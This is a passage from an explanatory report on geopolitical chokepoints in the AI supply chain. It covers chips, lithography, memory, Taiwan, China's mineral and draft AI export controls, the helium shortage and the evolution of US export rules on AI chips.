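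Now suppose the country could spend $5 billion in advance on a program that halves T to 12 months. That would save it $24 billion in a cut-off, so the program is worth the money if the chance of a cut-off is above about 21 percent (5 ÷ 24). While the supplier seems reliable and the country puts the chance at 5 percent, it won't fund the program. If the supplier's government then cuts off another country and the estimate rises to 50 percent, the program is clearly worth funding. Once it is complete, a cut-off can cost the country at most $24 billion, so the supplier's government has lost half its leverage over a country it did not cut off.

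In 2018, Washington barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that could not operate without American parts. The pressure worked. Within months, ZTE agreed to pay a large fine and replace its leadership, and Washington lifted the ban. But Farrell and Newman report that the ban also appears to have made China's government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips altogether.

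Even a threat to cut a country off can lead countries to build alternatives. During the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT. They didn't do it then, but President Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

### Using leverage now or saving it

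Sim and colleagues conclude that a government should treat a chokepoint mainly as a deterrent, holding it together with allies, letting others know it exists, and rarely using it. Farrell and Newman are also wary of overuse, especially against friends. They draw on the political scientist Daniel Drezner to argue that the United States is most likely to lose its position if its allies defect, because the allies control other important hubs or could credibly build their own.

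Saving leverage makes sense only if it will last. If a rival is already spending all it usefully can on a replacement, T will shrink whether or not anyone cuts the rival off, and unused leverage will be lost. People who favor early and strict controls on China can point out that Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban. Their opponents can point to the ban's effect on Chinese policy. Both are right about the history, so the disagreement is about how much American pressure sped China up, which is hard to measure.

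The choice also depends on whether the government wants to win a concession or to deny its rival the technology. A government that wants a concession does best if it never has to carry out its threat. The rival must also believe its promise to relent, because a rival that expects to lose access whatever it does has no reason to concede anything. A government that wants denial has to actually withhold the technology. It gains by delaying the rival, and it gains much only if the delay falls in a period when a lead in AI matters. A government can't fully pursue both aims with the same chokepoint, because it can't deny the rival chips that it has allowed as part of a bargain.

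The target may also retaliate with chokepoints of its own, as China has done with rare earths. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, treats that June's "framework deal" between Washington and Beijing as the moment when Americans began to experience what they had long done to others. A government therefore has to weigh its own exposure, along with its lost sales, before using leverage.

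### Headquarters in one country, factories in another

Legal reach can be hard to establish because a firm's head office and its factories are often in different countries. Liu and Turobov found that Swiss companies supply far more of the AI supply chain than Switzerland produces, while Vietnam hosts more steps, including chip assembly, than Vietnamese firms supply.

The Swiss and Vietnamese governments can each interrupt supply more easily than they can guarantee it. Switzerland could order a company based there to stop serving a particular customer and fine it if it refused. But the factory is abroad, and its host country could order it to keep delivering. Vietnam could stop finished chips at the port, but it could not make the foreign owner hand over its designs or its customers. The owner might also move the work to Malaysia, though that would take time.

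In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government moved to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands. China responded by restricting exports of chips from Nexperia's factory in China. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers needed them, and RUSI, a British defense think tank, cites the resulting disruption as a warning about relying on too few suppliers. Neither government could keep the carmakers supplied alone, because the Dutch had power over the head office and the Chinese had power over the shipments.

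A government can also gain leverage over a foreign company by controlling parts it buys. ASML's machines contain American components. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) writes that Washington could press the Dutch to refuse export licenses for China by threatening to cut off those components. The United States thus has some control over a chokepoint that is neither American-owned nor on American soil, but only until ASML can replace the parts.

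### How the United States lost its monopoly on satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) shows how countries respond to a dependence they dislike, even when the supplier is friendly and the service is free. The US military built GPS for its own use. *The 50th Anniversary of GPS* (2024), a Harvard paper, describes how it became a utility used by civilians worldwide. But until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own.

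In *Galileo and GPS*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Lewis (2004) explains that the White House stopped degrading the GPS signal years before its 2006 deadline, in large part because it feared that the practice was driving other countries to build their own systems. The change did not stop the Europeans from pursuing theirs, Galileo. A joint report by the European Commission and the European Space Agency concluded that Europe should not depend on others' space infrastructure. President Chirac of France said in 2001 that without Galileo, the EU would eventually become "an industrial and economic vassal of the United States". Aviation Today (2002) gave the reported cost of Galileo's first phase as 3.2 billion euros.

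American officials found this baffling. Lewis thought there was no chance that the United States would switch off GPS for Europe, and many Americans suspected that Europe's real motive was commercial. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defense ministries that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal. The objection was reasonable, but according to press reports the letter may have backfired because Europeans found it heavy-handed. By 2003 American officials had accepted that they couldn't stop Galileo and settled for making the two systems compatible. Lewis concluded that trying to prevent other countries' space programs does not work.

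China first joined Galileo as a partner, and Lewis warned at the time that China used such partnerships to learn. China then completed its own system, BeiDou, which has covered the whole world since 2020. Russia inherited GLONASS from the Soviet Union, let it decay to fewer than ten working satellites by 2001, and restored it to full strength a decade later. Each of these programs also had reasons other than American control of GPS. GLONASS began as a Cold War military system, and Lewis mentions national pride.

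Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, was planned for 2008 but offered its first services only in December 2016. The United States therefore kept its leverage for many years after others had decided to end their dependence on GPS. GPS kept its users when the alternatives arrived, because an ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems. The United States remains a leading provider of satellite navigation, but it can no longer leave another major country without it.

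### How far the comparison with AI goes

The motive is the same in AI, and probably stronger. Europeans built Galileo to guard against a cut-off that never came. In June 2026, however, a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that even users in allied countries lost access without warning.

Dependence is harder to escape at the frontier of AI than it was in satellite navigation. A navigation system that can locate a ship to within a few meters remains useful for decades, but the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If that continued, a country that spent five years catching up with today's leaders would find that the frontier cost 32 to 525 times as much as when it started. Europe and China could also build navigation satellites without American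 technology, whereas a country that wants its own AI supply chain needs advanced chips and the machines to make them, which others can withhold.

Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because anyone can download a published model and keep it, which was never possible with GPS. Späth observes that open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months, and he thinks this is the main reason that countries without a frontier lab still have access to very capable AI. Sim and colleagues cite Singapore, which can't feasibly train a frontier model but has adapted Chinese and American open models to the languages of its region. In the illustration above, T may be a few months for a good model and many years for the chips that run it. Threatening to withhold models therefore gives a government weaker and shorter-lived leverage than threatening to withhold chips, except over users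 who need the very best model.

In AI, the United States also depends on other countries, because it needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Chinese minerals. With GPS, Europe had no satellite service that the American military needed in return. The GPS signal was also free, so denying it to a country would have cost the United States no sales. When the US government stops Nvidia from selling a chip, Nvidia loses the revenue, and a Chinese competitor may gain it.

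## Who can cut off whom: chips, tools, memory and minerals

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in a February 2026 lecture that no country could produce even a moderately advanced chip on its own (reported in Regan, 2026, *Chips and Chokepoints*). Almost every government in the supply chain can therefore hurt some of the others by withholding supplies, and most are vulnerable to retaliation.

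Miller judges a dependence by its "supply elasticity", meaning how easily buyers can find another source or factories can make more. The supply of chips is much less elastic than that of most imports, and some steps in making them are far harder to replace than others. The replacement times below are rough estimates of how long a well-funded newcomer would need, based on how long comparable projects have taken.

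| Step | Leading firms and countries | Share | Why it is hard to copy | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About 75% together (2024) | Decades of code, tuned to each foundry's process | 5 to 10 years for the newest chips |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Unique light source and mirrors, thousands of suppliers | 5 to 15 years |
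| Leading-edge foundries | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) | TSMC: 72.5% of all foundry revenue (Q2 2026), about 90% of the most advanced chips | Skill that engineers gain only on a running production line | 4 to 5 years for an experienced firm's new plant, 10 or more for a newcomer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most of the capacity for AI chips | Precise joining of large, costly parts | 2 to 4 years |
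| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% (Q2 2026) | Requires mastery of ordinary memory first | 3 to 5 years |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US), then Google, Amazon and AMD (US) and Huawei (China) | Nvidia: more than half of AI compute (2025) | Software that developers already know | 2 to 3 years for a chip, longer for the software |
| Data centers | US, then China | About 75% and 15% of the computing power in a large sample (2025) | Money, permits and power | 1 to 3 years |
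| Electricity | China, then US | China generates more than twice as much as the US | Slow grid connections, scarce turbines and transformers | 3 to 7 years for a large plant |

### Design software and printing machines

The largest AI chips have more than 100 billion transistors, so engineers rely on software to arrange and check them. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers of this software to stop selling it to China without a license. It withdrew the order about six weeks later as part of a deal in which China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. A customer that loses its supplier can keep using its copy of the software, but it stops getting the updates that match the software to a foundry's newest process. In 2023, four years after Washington cut it off, Huawei announced that it and its Chinese partners had built design tools for 14-nanometer chips, a generation that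 was new in about 2014.

Lithography would take longer to replace. An EUV machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin each second, turning them into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine guides it with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to within less than the width of an atom. ASML shipped its first experimental machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until around 2019.

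Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China is moving faster than ASML did, perhaps because it knows that the method works and has hired former ASML engineers. But a factory needs many machines that run day and night, and ASML took years after its first prototypes to produce them.

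Japan gets less attention than the Netherlands, but Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat a wafer before printing. Liu and Turobov found that Japanese firms are involved in a broad range of the supply chain's layers, but in only a few elements of each. Allies also use chokepoints against each other. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened licensing for sales to South Korea of some of these coatings and two other materials used to make chips and displays. Korean chipmakers kept running, and they and their government invested in other sources.

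### Foundries and packaging

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4 percent, as Evertiq reported in *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

These figures cover every generation of chips, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips and overstate SMIC's position. The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多!全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, attributed SMIC's growth to consumer electronics, memory and the supporting chips in AI servers. The AI processors themselves were keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full.

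Copying TSMC takes production experience as well as money and machines, because a modern chip goes through roughly a thousand steps and small errors add up. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of the chips would survive all thousand steps (0.999 to the power of 1,000). At 99.99 percent, about 90 percent would. Engineers gain these last fractions of a percent by running a production line and correcting its faults, so a company that already makes millions of chips learns faster than a newcomer.

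Advanced packaging needs less extreme precision, so it should be easier to spread to more places, but it has still limited the supply of AI chips. TSMC's packaging capacity was effectively sold out into 2026 even before the Iran war, according to RealClearWire. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a large plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expects to start production in 2028.

### Memory

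The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung took about five sixths of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron took nearly all the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). South Korea could in principle stop the production of AI chips almost as completely as Taiwan could, but it has strong reasons not to. Both companies use American tools and run factories in China, and the country relies on the United States for its defense.

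A buyer can switch between these three suppliers quickly. Samsung's share rose from 21 to 33 percent in one quarter. SK hynix had trouble with data signals in its newest generation of HBM, which delayed customers' approval, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales against $7.6 billion.

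An outsider would find it much harder to make HBM. HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the same three companies had 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. A newcomer such as China's CXMT has to make good DRAM first, then learn to make thousands of tiny vertical connections through each layer and stack a dozen layers without spoiling any of them.

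### AI chips, data centers and electricity

Nvidia's position depends as much on its software as on its chips. Developers have written programs for its CUDA system since 2007, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. Google and Amazon have nevertheless designed their own AI chips and use them on a large scale, so a customer with enough engineers can replace Nvidia. TSMC is harder to replace because it makes the chips for all three companies.

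Data centers are easier to build than the equipment that goes into them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into its first large data center in 122 days. In a 2025 dataset of large AI clusters by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total. Data centers abroad can become targets. RealClearWire reports that drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026.

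Electricity is a limit on growth more than a chokepoint, because the United States and China each generate almost all of their own. China adds power plants much faster than the United States, where developers can wait years for a grid connection or a gas turbine even without foreign interference. China's surplus power is of limited use for AI while the country is short of chips, but it lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips.

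### Taiwan

Taiwan has the most valuable and most exposed position in the chain. China claims the island as its territory and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade would stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, and a blockade about half as much.

A blockade could shut down the factories by cutting off the fuel for their electricity. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, the island imports practically all of it as liquefied natural gas, and its storage tanks hold only about eleven days' supply. According to RealClearWire, Taiwan had been getting about a third of this gas from Qatar and had to find other sources quickly when the Iran war began. The government could ration power in favor of the chipmakers, but they would still have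 to get the finished chips past the blockade. Miller also warns of a devastating earthquake, which would do similar damage. It would have to be much worse than the strong earthquake of April 2024, which interrupted TSMC's production only briefly.

Existing data centers would keep running through a blockade, but growth would stop, and for a while the United States would keep whatever lead in compute it had at the start. Over several years, the loss of TSMC's chips might favor China, which already has to do without the best of them and has SMIC at home. But SMIC depends on imported machines and spare parts, and would probably lose those too.

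If China seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it could deny their chips to other countries but could hardly make the chips itself. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories "not operable", because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, software and parts in Europe, Japan and the United States.

TSMC has started to spread its production beyond Taiwan. Its first plant in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, more than four years after the company announced it. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made there, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona and expects the site eventually to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for the most advanced chips. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan, where TSMC also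 develops each new manufacturing process. Its plant in Japan makes older kinds of chips, as will the one it is building in Germany.

After a trade deal in January 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's chief negotiator called impossible. Many Taiwanese see the island's chip factories as a "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack an island whose chips it needs and that the United States depends on those chips too much to abandon Taiwan.

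Skeptics answer that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and that a leader willing to accept war with the United States would probably accept a chip shortage too. The absence of an invasion doesn't prove that chips deter Beijing, since the difficulty of landing an army and the risk of American intervention may be enough to deter it. Chips probably matter most if Beijing's decision whether to invade is otherwise close.

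American policy is weakening Taiwan's silicon shield in two ways. Export controls already keep China from buying the best chips, so it would lose less in a war, and each new plant in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose. Supporters of moving production can reply that depending on a single island is dangerous whether or not it deters anyone, and that Taiwan's security should rest on something more reliable. But new plants take years to build, and for most of that time the United States will have almost as much to lose as before.

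### China's mineral controls

China has a small share of the chip industry but a very large share of the materials trade. In August 2023, ten months after the first broad American controls on AI chips, it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on HBM and chipmaking tools, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025, it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, which are metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties, and for magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries had to stop some production lines.

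In the largest escalation, on 9 October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of a product's value. Beijing would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips. The United States had long claimed similar control over foreign-made chips because they were made with American tools. President Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent.

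He and President Xi agreed to a truce on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China soon also suspended the ban on gallium and germanium, though RealClearWire notes that licensing continued and that China still barred sales to US military users. The April licensing rules also stayed in force.

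In autumn 2026, after Xi visited the United States, the American and Chinese governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, still thought the truce fragile, as China Money Network reported in *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Suspended rules are easy to reinstate because they are already written.

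China's mineral export controls worked well as a threat, but they hurt other industries more than AI. AI processors are made mainly of silicon. Gallium goes into radar, lasers and power electronics, germanium into optical fiber and infrared lenses, and rare earth magnets into motors, hard drives and parts of chipmaking machines. A long cut-off would therefore affect AI through data center equipment and chipmaking tools, but it would affect cars and weapons sooner. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about a hundredth of one percent of its annual output. A company that couldn't finish its product for lack of a few grams of metal would lose a much larger share of its own output.

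### Why refining is harder to replace than mining

Rare earths aren't especially rare, and countries other than China have good deposits. In 2024 China mined about 70 percent of the world's supply but refined about 90 percent. For years the owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California sent much of its output to China for processing, so the United States still depended on China for the metal.

Rare earths are hard to separate because they occur together in rock and are chemically almost identical. A refinery dissolves the ore and mixes the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than another. Each pass separates very little, so the refinery repeats the step hundreds of times, and it must tune the process to each ore. The process also leaves toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. Chinese companies have decades of refining experience and many trained engineers.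 In 2025, Beijing extended its production quotas to imported ore.

Gallium and germanium are almost always byproducts. Producers extract gallium from the liquid left over when bauxite is refined into alumina, the raw material of aluminum, and get germanium mostly from zinc ores and coal ash. China makes nearly all the world's raw gallium because it has a large alumina industry and has installed the equipment to recover gallium. Other countries could add that equipment to existing plants in perhaps two or three years. But the world uses less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, and a new producer could go bankrupt as soon as China lifted its export controls and the price fell.

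Governments therefore have to guarantee a price as well as pay for a plant. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the owner of Mountain Pass and promised it a minimum price for ten years. Two months earlier, the Australian company Lynas had begun to separate dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, in Malaysia. Japan's experience suggests that the whole effort may be slow. After China held back shipments in 2010, Japan took a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

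### China's draft controls on AI technology

Beijing now proposes to restrict exports of AI technology as well. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may export only with a license or not at all (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, while the rest are in solar power and biomedicine.

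Chan (2026) reported in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that companies would be barred from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or agents built for defense and critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) or certain world-leading abilities could need a license. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The list of restricted technologies also includes some designs for AI processors and memory chips.

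The draft's exemptions are wide. It excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the technology would stay in China. But installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, according to a commerce ministry statement in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry promised nearly automatic licenses for companies that publish a model's weights, run their own computing centers abroad or send chip designs to foreign factories. The last of these promises suggests that Chinese chip designers still need foundries outside China.

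Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared until a final list takes effect. The requirement covers technology sales, licenses to foreign users and takeovers by foreign owners, including deals already under way. By 22 October, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

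The draft looks more like a review requirement than a ban. It does little to stop the spread of Chinese models, which serves Beijing's aim of having other countries use its technology. But it lets the government review a powerful model before the developer publishes the weights, while it can still stop their release. The government could also tighten the automatic licensing later. AsiaOne reports that in July officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models altogether, which would have gone much further.

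The commerce ministry gives misuse as one reason for the controls, which fits the ban on malicious code generators. The limits on chip designs and on models with world-leading abilities fit better with a wish to protect a commercial or strategic advantage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western countries' own rules on AI and other key technologies. For now, China can probably hurt other countries more by withholding refined metals than models, because importers have few other suppliers of the metals but can get good models from American companies.

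### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

The worst materials shock of 2026 was a side effect of war, not a deliberate attempt to put pressure on the chip industry. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas. On 2 March, Iranian drones knocked out its main gas complex, Ras Laffan. By then, the fighting had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to RealClearWire, about 200 special containers for liquid helium were stranded nearby, and spot prices rose by 40 to 100 percent.

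Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, flush out chemical residue and find leaks. It conducts heat very well and reacts with nothing, and Korean researchers saw no workable substitute for it in wafer cooling. Producers elsewhere can't easily make up a shortage, because their helium output depends on how much natural gas they process. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected supplies to take at least four to six months to return to normal even if the war ended at once. Other reports suggested that rebuilding the damaged equipment could take years.

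By late March the Swiss company VAT, which makes valves for chip factories, said the helium shortage was already affecting its production. TSMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries were not expecting serious disruption yet. They had some protection because a chipmaker that runs short of helium can save it for the products that earn the most, which are AI processors and HBM. Makers of cars, industrial equipment and weapons would be affected first because they mostly buy older, cheaper chips.

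Those older chips are hard to replace. In the interview *The Endless Chip War*, the engineer Kumar (2026) says that about two thirds of the chips made today use technology from before 2005. He points out that replacing them in aircraft or medical devices means redesigning the equipment and having it certified again, and that some military equipment needs them because they withstand harsh conditions better. By April, RealClearWire had found no public report of a delayed American weapons program, but it expected the effects to appear after companies had used up their stocks.

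RealClearWire also argues that the closure hurt the United States and its allies more than China. That is plausible for energy, since Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have little of their own, but less so for helium, since China also imports most of its helium and the United States is one of the largest producers. The claim that the closure worsened the gallium shortage is weaker still. The war stopped aluminum smelters in the Gulf, but producers recover gallium at an earlier step, when making alumina, and China does most of that recovery.

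Kumar traces earlier chip shortages to an earthquake in Japan, the Covid-19 pandemic and a bad forecast by Intel. Because demand rises and falls sharply, chipmakers are reluctant to pay for spare capacity, so even a small disruption can cause a shortage. In 2022 the war in Ukraine cut supplies of neon, which older lithography lasers need. The industry coped by recycling gas, drawing on stocks and shifting more work to EUV. Helium is harder to stockpile because the liquid warms up too much to use after about six weeks. The United States once had a large reserve of helium gas underground in Texas, but Congress ordered its sale in 1996, and the government has since sold it.

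## How US controls on AI chips work and where they leak

Most of the AI chips that Washington wants to keep out of China are made in Taiwan and never pass through American customs. US export controls therefore apply to the technology and the customer anywhere in the world, but they work only if someone notices when a company breaks them.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies withheld sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc and China for more than four decades, starting in 1950, through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on lists of restricted goods without signing a treaty. Any member could veto an exception, but each government enforced the lists itself, and some were much stricter than others. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied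 the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The export papers described the machines as simpler models.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, adopts its control lists by consensus and gives no member a veto over another's sales. The US government had little hope of agreeing on a common AI chip policy there, so it has relied on its own law and on understandings with a few allies.

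### What needs a license

A sale can need a license because of the item, the buyer or the use. BIS gives each controlled item a classification number, which is 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters need a license to send these to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations that exporters need a license to supply, even with goods that other buyers can get without one. Huawei has been on it since 2019. Controls on use apply to any buyer, for instance when an exporter knows that a part will go into a missile. The legal definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter who avoids asking about the use can still break the law.

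When an export requires a license, BIS may review applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban, or decide case by case. It can therefore loosen a control a great deal by changing how it reviews applications, without taking anything off the control list.

### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC makes chips partly with American machines, so the chip counts as a direct product of US technology. If it is powerful enough to be on the control list, TSMC needs a license from BIS to deliver it, even though no American company is a party to the sale. TSMC complies because BIS could fine it or stop its American suppliers from selling it machines, parts and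 software.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but Washington first used it on a large scale in 2020, against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. BIS extended the rule to AI chips in October 2022. A year later it put two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries on the Entity List and required foreign foundries to get a license before supplying them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* applied the same method to foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries because Washington preferred to rely on those governments' own controls.

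A foundry may not know who will end up with its chips. In 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made for a different customer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore says foundries must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, the designer has US approval or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

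### Measuring a chip's power

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look stronger or weaker by quoting a different format.

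| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | Legal until April 2025, then allowed again under license |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
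| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Restricted since its launch |

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster. A fixed threshold also becomes too low as chips improve. CoCom limited computer exports by speed, and the United States kept such limits after CoCom ended. By 1999 the limits were so outdated that an ordinary Apple desktop was too fast to sell to some fifty countries without a license.

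### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that were both fast at calculating (at least 4,800 on a measure equivalent to TPP) and fast at exchanging data with other chips (at least 600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but were legal because they had slower connections. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

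BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the connection speed test and added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by chip area), so that companies couldn't get around the threshold by selling several small chips in place of a large one. It also covered companies outside China with a Chinese parent. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits.

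The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions.
- Most of the world had national caps of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s per country. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count toward the cap. Trusted cloud companies could build more, but American ones had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.
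- China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained subject to a presumption of denial.

A company's tier depended on its ultimate parent. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. The rule also covered some model weights.

Supporters of the Diffusion Rule saw that chips could reach China through almost any country, so restricting exports to only a few countries would shift the shipments to others. But the rule also treated Poland, Switzerland and India as less trustworthy than Spain. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

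BIS didn't formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, and according to Morrison Foerster this left companies unsure which parts of it still applied. One question was whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed they did, wherever they were. Officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules. If there was one, Chinese firms may have used it to buy Nvidia's best chips for a year or more.

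The US also reversed its policy on direct sales to China more than once. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

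In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X fits just under both limits. According to the Federal Register text, a seller's shipments of a given chip to China can be at most half its shipments to US customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

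The cap would allow about 890,000 chips, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS thinks nobody can realistically control who uses the chips after delivery, so some of their computing power would end up helping the Chinese military. Supporters of the sales reply that using American chips keeps China dependent on them. Both can be true, and how much either matters depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many chips Beijing lets its companies buy.

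### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

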